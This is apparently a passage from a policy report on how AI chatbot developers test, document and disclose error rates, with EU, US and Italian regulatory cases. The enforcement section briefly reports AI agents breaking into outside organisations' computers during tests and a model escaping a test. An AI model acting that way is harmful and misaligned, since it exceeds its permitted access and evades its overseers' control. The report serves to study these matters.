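Suppose the developer asks 300 dose questions and finds no dangerous answer. It might be tempted to report a rate of zero, but the test supports a much weaker claim. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* trials is

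(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 1% and *n* at 300, the chance of finding no errors is about 5%. That result would be even less likely if the true rate were higher, so a developer who finds no errors can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general, a test with no errors puts the upper limit on the error rate at roughly 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

Such a test could easily miss the one-in-500 danger from the register. A model with that rate has a 55% chance of giving no dangerous answers to 300 questions. The developer would need to ask about 1,500 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

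To support a claim that the error rate is below 1 in 100,000, the developer needs about 300,000 trials without an error. A single error would raise the requirement to about 474,000. The trials must also resemble real use, so asking one easy question 300,000 times would prove very little.

### Pieces Technologies and Workado

Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, Texas, that sells software for drafting summaries of patients' records for hospital staff, made a claim of exactly this size. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2024), the company's website advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below .001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same limit.

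The Texas attorney general alleged that Pieces' figures were probably inaccurate and might have broken the state's law against deceptive trade practices. Pieces and the state settled in September 2024, so no court ruled on the allegations. Pieces denied any violation and told HIPAA Journal, a health-privacy publication, that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately.

A reader first needs to know what the company counted. One severe error per 100,000 summaries is a very different claim from one per 100,000 sentences or words. If a summary contained fifty sentences, a rate of 1 in 100,000 sentences would mean up to one faulty summary in 2,000. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company had recently announced more than 5.4 million summaries. Those could contain up to 54 severe errors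 if the rate is per summary, or up to 2,700 if it is per sentence and each summary has fifty sentences.

The company has plenty of summaries to check, but a clinician who spent five minutes comparing each one with the patient's record would need 25,000 hours to check 300,000, or more than twelve years of full-time work. A company that cannot afford this can check 3,000 summaries and, if none contains a severe error, advertise a rate below 1 in 1,000, which is less impressive but defensible.

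The settlement requires Pieces to disclose clearly what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* describes the disclosure duty as covering all of the company's advertising. The agreement lasts five years, though Pieces says the attorney general can end it after one. Letting the company choose between explaining and substantiating its metrics seems too generous, because it can define a metric perfectly and still report the wrong number.

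In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal law against deceptive advertising, imposed a stricter condition on Workado, which sold a detector meant to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. Workado advertised the detector as "98 percent" accurate, but according to the FTC's complaint, independent testing found only 53% accuracy on general-purpose content, hardly better than a coin toss. According to the FTC, the final order bars Workado from advertising the accuracy of its detection products unless it has competent and reliable evidence for its claims. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025).

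A larger sample might have settled the argument over Pieces, but it would not necessarily have helped Workado. The Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, records Workado's claim as covering all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. Covington's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025) explains that, according to the complaint, Workado had trained its detector only on academic abstracts and text from ChatGPT. Testing a million more abstracts would not have shown how often the detector was wrong about blog posts, however precise the error rate for abstracts became. A chatbot developer makes the same mistake if it tests its product on medical exam questions and then advertises the score to parents.

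### Testing the product people use

Before the November 2026 US elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Google's AI search features. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) covers more than 150,000 answers about 63 close races. The researchers took the questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the wording resembled what voters type.

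The study produced four error rates. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics, such as dates and deadlines, were outdated or wrong about a stated fact, but only 5.9% could have misled a voter into, say, missing a deadline. Across all questions, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error, and 10.9% contained either a clear error or a misleading claim. A critic could therefore accurately quote 13.9% and a developer 5.1%.

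Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI in which four chatbots made at least one factual error in nearly 36% of their answers about elections. The difference between this result, from May, and Gardner's, from October, isn't evidence that chatbots improved, because the two studies used different questions, products and definitions of an error.

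Gardner reports that about a third of Claude's answers on voting logistics contained errors or out-of-date facts, compared with about a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Anthropic objected, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results through Claude's website. Microsoft said that it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

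Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, since a developer interface can lack layers that the consumer app has. Meta and Google made the same complaint about a January 2024 test in which about fifty experts put election questions to five models through their developer interfaces. Meta told the researchers that its public product would have been more accurate, according to VOA, and Google said that Gemini might perform differently through its main interface. The organisers conceded in the Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn't have all the answers* (2024) that developer interfaces do not always give the same answers as the chatbots.

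But a chat product can do better or worse than the developer interface. In the comparison discussed earlier, Wang and colleagues found that chat products scored slightly lower on average than the same companies' developer interfaces. If the nonprofit's website check was large enough, its reply also answers most of the objection. Errors through the developer interface also matter in their own right, because other companies build products on it. A newspaper that had put Claude into a voting guide would want to know about them.

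The objection weakens the ranking of the seven products. If the testers reached some of them through a developer interface and others through the consumer app, part of the gap between one in three and one in ten could be due to the difference in route. The developer and its critics could easily settle such a dispute by sending the same few hundred questions through both routes on the same day and publishing all the answers.

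Testing only the consumer product comes close to showing what real users see, but it is slow. States United's *AI and Elections* used a free ChatGPT account, Google's AI in a private browser window, and Google's AI through an account with a history of reading sceptical material about elections. Its main round, in early 2026, collected only 402 responses. If these were split equally among the three conditions, each had 134, and an error rate of 14% in a group that small would have a margin of about six percentage points either way. The paper also notes that Google's answers had changed over time, apparently more for election questions than for others. A result therefore needs a date as well as a description of the account, the settings and the access route.

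### Long conversations and other languages

Most tests consist of separate questions, but people use these systems in conversations. If a model makes a mistake in 1% of its answers, and the mistakes are independent, a conversation with fifty answers has about a 40% chance of containing at least one mistake. Both rates are correct, so a developer should state whether the rate it publishes is per answer or per conversation.

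The mistakes are probably not independent. A model writes each answer from the whole conversation, including its own earlier mistakes. If it confuses two strengths of a syrup in its second answer, it may use the wrong strength to calculate a daily total in the fifth and reassure the father in the eighth. Researchers call this snowballing, and *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) argues that it happens faster in larger models. If that is right, a developer cannot assume that its next, bigger model will recover from mistakes more easily, even if it makes fewer of them on separate questions.

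To measure snowballing, testers can plant a false statement early in a conversation and record whether the model later corrects it, repeats it or builds on it. They can also ask the same question at the start of a conversation and after thirty exchanges. Each conversation should count as one trial in the sample-size calculation. Three hundred answers from ten conversations are much weaker evidence than the same number from 300 conversations, because one early mistake can spoil the rest of a conversation.

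An average error rate can also hide a language in which the product works badly. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's users write in Spanish and get wrong answers 10% of the time, while everyone else gets them about 0.5% of the time. The average is roughly 1%, which looks fine to a manager who sees only that figure. A test in one language can't reveal the problem. Every question in the original AA-Omniscience test, for example, is in English, and many of its sources are from English-speaking countries.

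In the voting study, 32% of the Spanish questions got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. These don't count as false statements, so the overall error rate could make the Spanish service look safer when it was less useful. When the Spanish answers cited official sources, only 15% of the citations led to a page in Spanish, so many voters could not easily have checked what they read. A developer should report wrong answers and missing answers separately for each language. It also needs enough trials in each, because 300 trials without an error in English don't show how accurate the system is in Spanish.

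### Errors by automated graders

Nobody can read 150,000 answers carefully, so developers often use a second model to grade the first. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) warns that such graders can be biased and can miss the same errors as the model they grade. If both learned from the same mistaken web page, the grader will pass the mistake. Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests, four of which use a language model as the grader, and note that it may sometimes accept a confident bluff as correct.

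Artificial Analysis compared several graders with human markers and chose the one that agreed with them most, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even so, a right answer is hard to define. The grader's instructions require a number to be correct to the last significant figure, but also accept 1.75 metres for a man who is 1.73 metres tall. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording might favour models from the same family.

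A grader's mistakes matter most when real errors are rare. Suppose a chatbot is wrong in 1% of its answers. The grader catches 80% of those errors, but it also marks 2% of the correct answers as wrong. The measured rate is then

1% × 80% + 99% × 2% = about 2.8%

The measured rate is nearly three times the true one, and about seven in ten of the supposed errors are false alarms. If the developer knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake, it can work backwards:

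true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate − miss rate)

In this example, the corrected error rate is (2.78% − 2%) ÷ (1 − 2% − 20%) = 1%. The correction works poorly for very rare errors, because even a tiny mistake in the estimated false-alarm rate can be larger than the error rate being measured. A grader with a 2% false-alarm rate could not, on its own, confirm a claimed error rate of 1 in 100,000.

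Another shortcut is to ask the model the same question several times and flag it when the answers differ. Ganesh and Shokri found that techniques for detecting hallucinations detect inconsistency rather than falsehood. They would therefore flag a model that alternates between two doses but miss one that gives the same wrong dose every time. The consistent error is more dangerous because the father who asks twice will feel reassured.

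People still have to do part of the marking. For the medicine doses, two pharmacists could independently review every answer the grader flags and a random sample of those it passes, and a third could settle disagreements. The developer needs the random sample, even though almost all of it will be fine, to find out how many dangerous answers the grader misses.

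## Documenting limits for regulators and business customers

Once the pharmacists have marked the answers, the developer knows roughly how often its model gives a dangerous dose, but the pharmacy that builds on the model doesn't. The EU and two American states require developers to document their models, but their laws don't make the developer of an ordinary chatbot give its business customers an error rate.

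### What the AI Act requires for every model

The AI Act's documentation rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission counts any model as general-purpose if it generates language, images or video and took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. Every well-known chatbot runs on such a model.

The developer has to keep two sets of documents. Under the current text of the Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 53*, the set for authorities covers how the developer trained and tested the model and "the results of its evaluation". The developer must give it to the EU's AI Office or a national authority on request. The other set goes to companies that build on the model, and must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. Two annexes to the Act, reproduced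 in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* and the European Commission's *Annex XII*, list the minimum contents.

| Information | For authorities (Annex XI) | For companies building on the model (Annex XII) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, usage policy, release date, licence | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Data used for training and testing | In detail | Type, origin and selection |
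| Computing power and energy used | Yes | No |
| Evaluation results and metrics | Listed only for the most capable models | No |
| A specified error rate | No | No |

Article 53 requires evaluation results for every model, even though Annex XI lists them only for the most capable ones. Those results will usually include numbers, but the Act doesn't specify which, so a developer that never tested its model on medicine doses has no dose results to hand over. The Commission may set methods for measuring what goes into Annex XI, and the Act singles out computing power and energy. A regulator could therefore end up with comparable figures for two models' electricity use but none for how often they are wrong. The Commission can also amend both annexes as technology develops, so it might be able to add an error rate without a new law.

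The pharmacy's best argument is that Article 53 requires a "good understanding" in addition to the minimum list in Annex XII. Suppose the developer completes every item on the list but leaves out its finding that the model confuses two strengths of the same medicine. The pharmacy would learn the number of parameters, which is useless to a pharmacist, but not the limitation that matters most. On a natural reading, the developer has broken the Act. It could reply that it disclosed a general weakness on medical questions, and that Article 53 also protects trade secrets. It remains unclear how much detail a "good understanding" requires.

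Developers of open-source models do not have to produce either set of documents if they publish the model's parameters and architecture and let anyone use, change and share it, unless the model is among the most capable. Business customers who build on an exempt model are therefore not entitled to the documents, and a pharmacy that chooses a small open model to save money may have to do all the testing itself.

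The documents can also become inaccurate when a customer trains the model further. If the pharmacy does this with its own leaflets, the Commission treats it as the provider of a new model only if the training takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original. Almost no customer will get near that threshold, but much less training can change how a model answers dose questions, and the original developer's test results would then no longer apply.

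### The code of practice

A developer can follow a voluntary code of practice, which includes a model documentation form, to show that it complies. Each item is marked for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. The transparency chapter, reproduced in the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), covers the general part of Annex XI and the whole of Annex XII. Neither lists an error rate, so a developer can fill in the items they require without stating one.

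Following the code doesn't by itself establish that a developer has complied with the law. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, notes that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Meeting a formal European standard would create that presumption, and the authority would then have to show why the developer had still broken the rules.

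### Extra duties for the most capable models

The Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Under Article 55, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces, the developer of such a model must also evaluate it by standardised, state-of-the-art methods, attack it deliberately to find weaknesses, reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The developer's documents for authorities must also describe the evaluation results, the metrics and the method for identifying limitations.

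This is the closest the general-purpose rules come to requiring error rates, but the information goes to authorities, and the pharmacy has no right to see it. The tests also have a different purpose, which is to assess systemic risks. These are risks that can spread at scale and significantly affect the EU market, for example through harm to public health. A lawyer could argue that a wrong dose repeated to thousands of parents qualifies, but the examples in EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) are much larger, including chemical and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI.

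### Accuracy figures for high-risk systems

The AI Act does require accuracy figures for high-risk AI systems, a separate category. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires the instructions for such a system to declare its "levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics". Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe known circumstances that could lower the accuracy and, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups of people.

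The Act classifies systems largely by intended purpose, so the same language model can fall under very different rules. If an employer's software uses it to rank job applicants, the instructions must include the ranking's accuracy. Nobody has to state an accuracy figure when a general chatbot uses it to answer a father's question about fever medicine, because a general chatbot has no purpose specific enough to place it on the high-risk list.

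Even the high-risk rules do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed them in July 2026 because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules for uses such as recruitment and credit, originally due in August 2026, now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. Software that recommends a dose for a particular patient can count as a medical device, depending on its stated purpose. The maker of such a pharmacy tool might therefore have to declare its accuracy from August 2028.

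A pharmacy's tool might also be exempt because of its launch date. A high-risk system already on the market when its rules start must follow them only if its design later changes significantly. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030 regardless. A pharmacy that launched its tool in July 2028, before the rules start, and did not change the design would not have to provide accuracy figures. Companies often replace the models behind their products, so the exemption may not last long, though they could dispute whether a new model is a significant change of design.

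When the rules do apply, they should help the pharmacy get figures from the developer. Article 25 requires the maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of a component, such as the model inside it, to agree in writing on the information the maker needs to comply. The Omnibus introduced fines for breaching this duty. A pharmacy that must declare its tool's accuracy would have a strong reason to demand the developer's dose results.

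### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

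The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Developers of the most capable models got additional questions about Article 55. The requests went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

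The Commission has since concentrated on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke into outside organisations' computers during tests. In September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the Commission as investigating both companies and notes doubts about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. By late November the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents there were and what they had changed afterwards (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). None of these reports mentions a fine or a formal finding that either company broke the Act.

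None of them mentions a case about poor documentation of everyday errors either. The pharmacy could try to start one, since the AI Office has opened a complaints channel for companies that build on other companies' models. But officials might struggle to check the developer's answers. Uuk summarises an open letter in which three civil-society groups and several researchers argue that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They urge the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results.

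### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 to developers of "frontier" models, which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. When these developers release a new model, they must publish a report on its intended uses, restrictions on use, supported languages and kinds of output. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their assessments of those risks and state how far outside evaluators took part.

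SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as a cyberattack, help with making a biological weapon, or a model evading its developer's control.

Wrong doses fall outside this definition however many there are. In the risk register, about a hundred users a year act on a dangerous answer. If sixty of them were seriously injured, the total would exceed fifty, but each injury would be a separate incident, and none would be of a listed kind. A developer could publish a complete SB 53 report on a model and leave out everything it knew about doses. The developer must list the languages the model supports, but it doesn't have to disclose that the model is wrong twenty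 times as often in one of them.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and the amended version closely follows California's law, including its focus on catastrophic risk. Large developers must publish a safety framework and a report with each new model. The act also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

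The focus on catastrophes is defensible because complaints about a pandemic would come too late to prevent it, whereas a customer who gets wrong doses may notice and complain. Ordinary consumer law also covers false claims about accuracy, as in the Pieces Technologies case, but a developer can often avoid breaking it by saying very little.

### Writing a useful entry

A developer that wants its documents to prevent injuries has to go beyond these laws. Suppose the documentation for the hypothetical chatbot's model contains this entry:

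> The model may make mistakes on medical questions. Customers should use it with care.

The entry will always be true, so it gives the pharmacy no reason to do anything in particular. The invented replacement below is for companies that use the model through the developer interface. The developer's own chatbot no longer states doses for children, but the underlying model still does.

| Part | Entry |
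|---|---|
| Task | Stating a dose of over-the-counter fever medicine for a child |
| Test | 3,000 questions in parents' own wording, put to the current model version in October 2026 without web search; two pharmacists marked every answer |
| Result | 6 dangerous answers, or 1 in 500 (95% interval: about 1 in 1,400 to 1 in 230) |
| Population | Questions in English about children aged 1 to 11; not tested for babies, other languages or children taking other medicines |
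| Known failure | Confuses two strengths of the same liquid. 5 of the 6 dangerous answers came from the 600 questions that did not state the strength |
| Advice | Do not let the model state a child's dose. If a product must discuss doses, have it ask for the strength on the bottle and send the answer to a pharmacist before the parent sees it |

The known failure is probably the most valuable line, because it lets the pharmacy estimate its own risk. The model was dangerously wrong on 1 in 120 questions without a strength and 1 in 2,400 questions with one. If half of the pharmacy's customers leave the strength out, instead of a fifth as in the test, the expected rate is

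½ × 1/120 + ½ × 1/2,400 = about 1 in 230

This is more than twice the headline figure. The estimate is rough because it rests on six answers, but the vague entry would not have supported any estimate. The line also suggests a simple fix, asking every parent for the strength.

Without the population line, a pharmacy might assume that the result covers newborn babies, for whom an overdose is especially dangerous. A developer may be embarrassed to write "not tested", but doing so shows the customer where to do its own testing. Article 53 requires developers to keep their documents up to date, so when they release a new version of the model, they should repeat the test or note that the old result may no longer hold.

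The entry would still be of little use to the father, who will never read a developer's documentation.

### What published documents leave out

Few real documents come close to this. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. Developers usually filled in the section on training, but only about 17% of the cards had a section on limitations and about 15% had one on evaluation. Rao and colleagues later found a similar pattern in a much larger sample, but neither study provides much evidence about the large companies.

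The December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a ranking by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored thirteen large developers on their disclosure of a hundred items of information. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024, but both the items and the list of companies had changed, so the fall doesn't prove that the same firms became more secretive. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies revealed least about their training data, the computing power they used and what happens after release, including how people use the models and what effects the models have.

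The index measures disclosure, not safety, so a developer could earn a high score by describing a dangerous model in full.

Documentation for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking travel or changing files, seems to be even sparser. The 2025 AI Agent Index, published in early 2026, examined thirty prominent agents and found that only four had agent-specific system cards. A card for the underlying model is a poor substitute because it may report how often the model makes false claims but not how often the agent deletes the wrong file.

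The best system cards contain error rates. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 reported that about 5% of answers from GPT-5's reasoning version contained at least one major factual error, compared with about 22% for the older o3. The prompts resembled real ChatGPT traffic and the models could search the web, but an average across all subjects would still be too general for the pharmacy.

### Reasons for withholding detail

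Developers often cite trade secrets as a reason to withhold information, and the laws partly allow this. Article 53 protects confidential business information, and SB 53 lets a developer redact trade secrets if it describes what kind of information it removed and why. The argument is reasonable for training methods, which a competitor could copy, but weak for error rates, because knowing that a model confuses two strengths of a syrup doesn't help anyone build a better model. Annex XII already requires developers to tell their customers the number of parameters, which many companies guard far more closely than test results.

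Details may also help people who want to misuse the model, which is a good reason not to publish the exact wording that gets it to explain how to make a weapon. The developer can still publish how often such attempts succeed and give the wording only to authorities, which the AI Act requires to keep it confidential. Few entries about ordinary mistakes raise this problem. For example, knowing that a chatbot is unreliable about children's fever medicine does not help someone who wants to poison a person.

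Test questions are harder to disclose. If a developer publishes all 3,000, they may end up in the training data of later models, which could then score well by reproducing memorized answers. The developer can avoid this by publishing only a few dozen examples and the marking rules, and letting an outside auditor see the rest.

Another, less flattering reason is that developers can lose customers by being candid. If one developer reports a dangerous answer in every 500 and its competitor publishes no figure, a careless buyer may choose the competitor, whose model could be worse. A developer can't solve this problem alone, but regulators could solve it by making every developer run the same test and publish the result. Large customers could also solve it by refusing to buy a model without a published result. A pharmacy chain can insist on this much more easily than the father can.

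## Warning users that answers may be wrong

A father who asks a chatbot about his child's fever can learn about its limits only from what appears on his screen. European law requires less disclosure there than one might expect.

### What the AI Act requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The information must be clear and reach them no later than the first exchange. The current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 50*, does not require a warning that the answers may be wrong.

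The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that the duty is meant to prevent overreliance and help people decide how far to trust an answer. But the notice only has to disclose that the system is an AI, which is a poor guide to how often it is wrong. On learning that he is talking to a machine, the father might trust it less than he would trust a pharmacist, or more if he thinks that computers never misread a label.

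The guidelines are stricter about the form of the notice. A sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is calling the chatbot an "assistant". One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but the Commission expects providers to repeat it in riskier settings, including health, legal and financial advice. The exception for obvious cases hardly ever covers a chatbot open to the general public, but it may cover a diagnostic tool that only trained health professionals can use.

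The pharmacy in this case offers the chatbot under its own name, so the Article 50 duty falls on the pharmacy, and a national authority would normally enforce it. The EU's AI Office oversees companies that supply both the model and the chatbot. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Either kind of company could comply with Article 50 by telling users "You are talking to an AI", even if the chatbot then recommended a dangerous dose.

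### Three Italian cases

Article 50 leaves other disclosure duties in place. EU consumer law, for example, forbids businesses to mislead customers about a product's main characteristics, whether by false statements or omissions. In 2025 Italy's competition authority, AGCM, opened three investigations on this basis into companies it suspected of telling users too little about hallucinations.

The law firm BDK Advokati's *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue* argues that a person who chooses one chatbot over another makes a commercial decision, even if both are free, and needs to know about hallucinations to make it properly. Failing to disclose them can also affect later decisions about health, money or legal matters. *Delibera 307/25/CONS* (2025), from Italy's communications regulator AGCOM, quotes AGCM's allegation that people without adequate information would choose a chatbot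 mistakenly believing they could fully rely on its results.

The Chinese company DeepSeek already showed two notices when AGCM opened its case in April 2025. According to AGCM's decision (2025), the notice below the box where users type read "Generated by AI, for reference only". The other, inside answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance, read "This response is AI generated, for reference only". Both were in English even when the user wrote in Italian. DeepSeek's terms of use did mention errors, but BDK Advokati notes that the terms were also only in English and that users had to scroll to the bottom of the home page to find them.

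DeepSeek argued that its users were already well enough informed, and that no company had found a way to eliminate hallucinations. In December 2025 AGCM accepted commitments from DeepSeek, made them binding and closed the case without ruling on whether the old notices broke the law.

DeepSeek promised a permanent banner in Italian below the typing box. In English, it reads "AI-generated content. Always check the accuracy of the answers, which may contain inaccuracies". The banner appears whenever a user writes in Italian, and clicking it opens the terms of use, which DeepSeek agreed to translate. The registration page shows a similar warning before the button that creates an account. Answers to medical, legal and financial questions carry an additional banner that reads "This answer is AI-generated. Check its accuracy."

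DeepSeek also promised to reduce the errors themselves by filtering poor material out of its training data, training its models on specialised questions and answers, and giving them access to current information from authoritative sources. The decision sets no numerical target, so it would be hard to prove that DeepSeek had broken it. AGCM welcomed the promise but considered the new notices sufficient on their own.

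The company had 90 days to carry out the measures and 120 to report back. If it fails to comply, AGCM can fine it between €10,000 and €10 million, and for repeated failures can suspend its business for up to 30 days.

Mistral AI, a French developer, argued instead that everybody knows AI can hallucinate, according to AGCM's (2026) decision on its chatbot, Le Chat. It also pointed to a help page about hallucinations, terms of service that users could open from a pop-up on their first visit, and advice within the answers. Mistral AI said in its commitments that when users asked about health, law or tax, Le Chat already recommended checking the results and consulting a professional.

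AGCM closed this case in February 2026, again after accepting commitments. On the website, Le Chat now carries a permanent notice in Italian that means "Le Chat can make mistakes. Check the answers. Find out more." The app has less space, so its notice is shorter: "Possible errors in the answers. Find out more." Both link to terms of service that Mistral has translated and expanded to include a warning not to treat the answers as a substitute for professional advice. Mistral also agreed to translate its whole website within four months.

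The last case concerned NOVA AI, a service from the Turkish company ScaleUp that gives users access to several chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. BDK Advokati reports that, according to AGCM, NOVA AI had no warning about hallucinations and gave confusing information about which chatbots users would get and what a paid subscription added. ScaleUp agreed to make clear that NOVA AI provides one interface to several chatbots and doesn't combine or process their answers.

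AGCM announced the outcome of all three cases on 30 April 2026 in *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks*. All three services now show a permanent warning in Italian below the chat window and give clearer information before people register or pay. The NOVA AI case matters most to deployers such as the pharmacy, because it suggests a company selling access to another company's model needs its own warning, even if the developer already shows one elsewhere.

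The decisions do not bind other companies, but Cordone (2026), in *Transparency Of Information And Generative Artificial Intelligence*, reads the DeepSeek decision as a clear sign of what AGCM considers effective. AGCM praised the new banners for their language, their visibility and their links to fuller terms, and thought the word "always" made DeepSeek's banner stronger. These are good reasons to prefer the new banner to "for reference only", which contains no instruction for the user.

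However, AGCM's DeepSeek and Mistral decisions cite no test of whether people notice the banners or check more answers because of them. AGCM also says that Mistral's notice, both on the website and in the app, clearly invites users to verify the answers, but the app's shorter version contains no such invitation. Neither company has to state in its banner how often its chatbot is wrong, or about what.

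Another Italian regulator, AGCOM, may ask for something different. It refused to give AGCM an opinion on the first two cases because it considers these chatbots similar to search engines and therefore subject to the EU's Digital Services Act, which it enforces in Italy. To show how they differ, AGCM typed "Hi, how are you?" in Italian into Google, which returned results about a song by Dalida, and into DeepSeek, which said that it was fine and asked how the user was.

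### The decline of medical disclaimers

Mistral was probably right that most people have heard that AI makes mistakes, but knowing this doesn't help them recognise a particular mistake. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with how likely the model was to be right. People tended to overestimate the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

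A disclaimer inside the answer might correct this impression, but by early 2025 models had almost stopped giving one. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions that patients commonly search for, asking each question three times. They counted the answers stating that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice.

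| Year of the models' release | Answers with a medical disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it is an unreliable starting point for measuring the decline. The 2024 average combines very different rates. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave a disclaimer 57% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave one 2.5% of the time. Among the 2025 models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave none.

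Disclaimers were rarest in answers about medication, where the father needs one. Across all the models, they appeared in 2.5% of those answers, compared with 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a disclaimer in 81% of its answers on mental health but only 0.3% of those on medication. Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers may have paid more attention to emotionally sensitive subjects than to clinical accuracy.

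The researchers also showed the models mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin, and reported that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash alone gave disclaimers for 27% of mammograms, 69% of chest X-rays and 26% of skin images, so a simple average of the four 2025 models would be about 10%. This discrepancy does not affect the figure for written questions.

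The decline may have been less serious for users than the study's method makes it look. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to consult a doctor as a warning, though it is arguably more useful to a worried parent than "I am an AI". They also tested the models through developer interfaces, so they would have missed any permanent banner in the chat product. Their results show that models stopped giving one kind of warning, but not that patients came to more harm as a result.

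Sharma and colleagues found that models that interpreted images more accurately tended to give fewer disclaimers. On average, answers from a better model need fewer warnings, but its rare errors may be more dangerous, because people who have received a hundred good answers have less reason to check the next one.

### Experiments on disclaimers and expressed uncertainty

The evidence that general disclaimers change anything is weak. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short paragraphs about finance, medicine and AI. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer, and others had one in plain or bold text at the end or in a banner at the top. The participants, most of them highly educated, gave 378 sets of ratings. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.40 for bold text, 3.26 for the banner and 3.23 for plain text. Placement had no statistically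 significant effect.

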